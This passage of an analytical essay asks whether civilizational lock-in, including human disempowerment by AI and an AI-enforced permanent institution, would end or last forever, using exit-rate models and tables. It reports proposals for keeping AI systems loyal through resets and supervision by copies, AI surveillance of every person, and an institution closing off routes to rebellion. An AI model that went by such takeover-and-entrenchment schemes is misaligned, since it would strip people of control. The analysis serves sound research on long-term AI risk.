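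**Keeping AI systems loyal.** Error correction preserves the stored goals, but the AI systems that act on them have to learn about the world, and learning might change what they pursue. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards. For an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original mind, show each the evidence in a different order, and let them discuss the case. It could frequently reset its other systems to a state it had already tested, and have copies with less experience supervise those that had learned more. If an argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could avoid it. At the extreme, it could halt all philosophical and technological progress.

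The institution would also need AI systems with the right goals. Finnveden and colleagues consider this easier than the general problem of aligning AI, because systems of roughly human ability would be enough. The institution could also use slow and expensive methods, since it would have no competitors. They still regard the AI systems' loyalty as the least certain part of their case. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

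**Preventing disruption.** Here Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space. If necessary, it could assign an AI system to watch each person. They estimate that in 2022 ten dollars bought an hour of computing at least roughly equal to a human brain's, and they expect the price to fall.

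Natural disasters would threaten such an institution less than they threaten humans. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters pose an existential risk to humanity of about 1 in 10,000 per century. At a constant rate, the mean wait for such a catastrophe is a million years. AI systems with nuclear power could survive years without sunlight after an impact or a supervolcanic eruption, and biological epidemics would not affect them.

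Three exits remain: contact with a powerful alien civilization, the end of usable resources, and a physical event that disrupts the whole universe. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability over millions of years, because a society could last that long on Earth without developing any further. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible if aliens don't interfere. These claims are about very small exit rates rather than rates of zero. By their definition, a feature of society becomes locked in when its previously uncertain long-term outcome narrows to a much smaller set of likely possibilities. A metastable institution can meet this definition, which doesn't require an exit rate of zero.

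MacAskill largely accepts this case and adds other causes of stability. Rulers who no longer aged could stay in power themselves, or design citizens who supported them. If star systems were much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely, even without a world government. He is not confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it is likely enough to matter.

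### Hanson's and Karnofsky's doubts

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) questions whether immortality implies stable values. He points out that firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last for ever too, but it deteriorates as people modify it. He also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning leaves untouched.

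Frequent resets to a tested state would answer part of this objection. They would not help an institution that had to keep adapting to a changing world, because it would need new systems and new tests. An institution that stopped all development could avoid that need, but it might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

Hanson also doubts that a single power will take over the world, and he expects even a lasting world power to face alien rivals in roughly a billion years. MacAskill favours central institutions strong enough to limit competition while humanity works out what it values. Hanson sees more danger in this remedy, because such institutions could themselves stop values from changing.

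In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky (2021) finds stability for billions of years plausible but is "far from confident" in his reasoning. He thinks that technology could remove many causes of change, including ageing, the replacement of generations and governments' limited ability to monitor their societies. He considers competition between societies the cause least likely to disappear. It might end if one power gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements were easy to defend. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi names similar conditions and finds it hard to see how competitive pressure could stop without at least one of them.

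If competition continues, a rival can defeat any institution, so none is an absorbing state. The general outcome could still be predictable. Karnofsky suggests that competition might fill the galaxy with beings that do little except gather resources. Each of their societies could be short-lived while the overall pattern lasted far longer, just as a Moran population can keep changing its mix of A and B after losing C.

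Both Karnofsky and Finnveden and colleagues also argue that societies will tend to become locked in eventually, because an open society has a new chance of becoming locked in every year. If that chance stays constant and lock-in is absorbing, lock-in is certain to happen and will never end. If lock-in is metastable, the share of time society spends locked in also depends on the exit rate. For example, if an open society lasts a thousand years on average and a locked-in one a million, open periods will keep returning, but society will be locked in 99.9 percent of the time in the long run, just as the particle spends most of its time in the deeper of its two valleys.

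### If the wait exceeds any horizon

Someone may object that the distinction is idle if τ is far longer than any horizon that matters. For a horizon T of 100 years and two illustrative values of τ, the chance of escape, 1 − e^(−T/τ), comes to:

| Mean escape time τ | Chance of escape within 100 years |
|---|---|
| 10⁴ years | 1.0% |
| 10¹⁰ years | 1 in 100 million |
| Infinite (absorbing) | 0 |

For people alive when the failure happens, the second case is practically as final as the third. They could not tell the two apart by waiting, because a century without an escape shows only that τ is probably at least 33 years. The objection is therefore correct for someone who can only wait.

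People may, however, be able to change the rates. If they open a new exit with a rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of escape within a century rises to about 63 percent, whether τ was previously 10⁴ or 10¹⁰ years. The operators of the 1,000 servers did something similar when they reduced 10⁸³ lifetimes to eleven. No action can end a truly absorbing state, because a model that included such an action would give the state a positive exit rate. Someone who wrongly believes that a failure is absorbing may therefore give up on a possible recovery.

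This reply is weaker against an institution that anticipates resistance. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would use its dominance to stop people from opening new exits. The chance that its opponents succeed is then already part of τ, so adding it separately would count it twice.

### Exits that do not lead to recovery

A metastable failure will end, but something worse may follow. Suppose that people regain control at a rate r of 0.001 a year and die out at a rate x of 0.004 a year. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Since each exit occurs with a probability proportional to its rate, the failure ends in recovery with probability

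r/(r + x) = 0.001/0.005 = 20%.

The failure lasts 200 years on average, and in four out of five cases it ends in extinction. A shorter escape time can even be bad news, as the values for r = 0.001 show:

| Extinction rate x per year | Mean duration of the failure | Recovery comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 333 years | 33% |
| 0.004 | 200 years | 20% |
| 0.008 | 111 years | 11% |

Halving the extinction rate makes the failure last longer but gives people a better chance of recovering from it, even though r stays the same.

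If r is exactly zero and x is small but positive, the failure is still metastable, but nobody ever recovers. The failure and extinction then form an absorbing set together, although the failure alone is not absorbing. The argument for metastability therefore shows that most failures would end, but not that people could undo them. To show that people could undo a failure, one also has to know which states can follow it.

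| Failure | Exits that could lead to recovery | Other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | None among living people; perhaps re-creation from stored genomes | Another species or aliens build a civilization |
| Spreading agents | Operators remove all copies, or the copies die out by chance | A more harmful agent displaces them |
| Harmful convention | Stray choices, committed agents, retraining | The agents adopt a worse convention |
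| Human disempowerment | AI systems break down, or people replace them | Extinction |
| AI-enforced institution | Its goals drift, its rulers change their minds, or people rebel | Aliens conquer it, or usable resources run out |

The last row is the most troubling. The exits that Finnveden and colleagues consider unavoidable are all in the right-hand column, and the institution would work to close those in the middle column. If it closed them all, it would still be certain to fall, but recovery would follow only if the conquerors brought it about.

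### Exit rates that fall over time

The argument also assumes that exit rates don't shrink towards zero, but a failure may entrench itself. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution doesn't have to be very stable at first. It could make itself stable enough to last a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for a few centuries. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, a world government is very likely to stay in power for 10 years, and during that time it makes itself very likely to last another 20, then another 40, and so on.

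Suppose that the exit rate t years after the failure is r₀·e^(−kt), so that it starts at r₀ and falls at rate k. The probability that the failure is still in place at time t is e to the power of minus the exit rate added up until then:

exp[−(r₀/k)·(1 − e^(−kt))].

As t grows, this approaches e^(−r₀/k), the chance that the failure never ends. With the illustrative values r₀ = 0.02 and k = 0.05, this chance is e^(−0.4), or about 67 percent.

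| Years since the failure | Exit rate per year | Has already ended | Will still end if it hasn't yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 22% | 14% |
| 50 | 0.16% | 31% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.013% | 33% | 0.3% |

The exit rate is positive at every finite time, so the failure never enters an absorbing state, yet two-thirds of such failures last for ever. The failure isn't metastable either, because a metastable state is certain to end. Similarly, a growing population with no ceiling can escape extinction even though extinction is possible at every finite time. So step 2 can be true while the argument's conclusion is false.

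Whether exit is certain depends on whether the exit rate, summed over all time, is finite. MacAskill gives no failure probabilities for his stages of 10, 20 and 40 years. If the stages keep doubling in length and the government has a 10 percent chance of falling in each, the sum is infinite and the government is certain to fall eventually. But 35 percent of such governments last for ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and 12 percent last for twenty, or about 10 million years. Their mean duration is infinite even though they all fall. If the chance of falling also halves with each stage, starting from 10 percent, about 81 percent never fall.

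If the exit rate has any lower limit above zero, the failure is again certain to end. Suppose that natural disasters destroy the institution at a rate of one in a million per year, whatever it does. An institution that would otherwise have lasted forever now lasts about a million years on average. The exit rate also can't keep falling toward zero if there are only finitely many degrees of entrenchment. In that case, the failure is certain to end if the highest degree has an exit, and can become absorbing in the ordinary sense if it has none.

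The physical exits don't clearly supply such a limit. Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will cut off all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. An institution that controlled its whole cluster by then would never meet an outside rival after that, so the exit through alien conquest would close. It would still run out of usable resources eventually, but that would end the institution rather than lead to recovery.

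When the exit rate falls over time, early action is much more valuable than later action. In the example with r₀ = 0.02 and k = 0.05, doubling the exit rate during the first ten years lowers the chance that the failure never ends from 67 to 57 percent. The same doubling a century later lowers that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Slowing the entrenchment by halving k to 0.025 lowers it from 67 to 45 percent.
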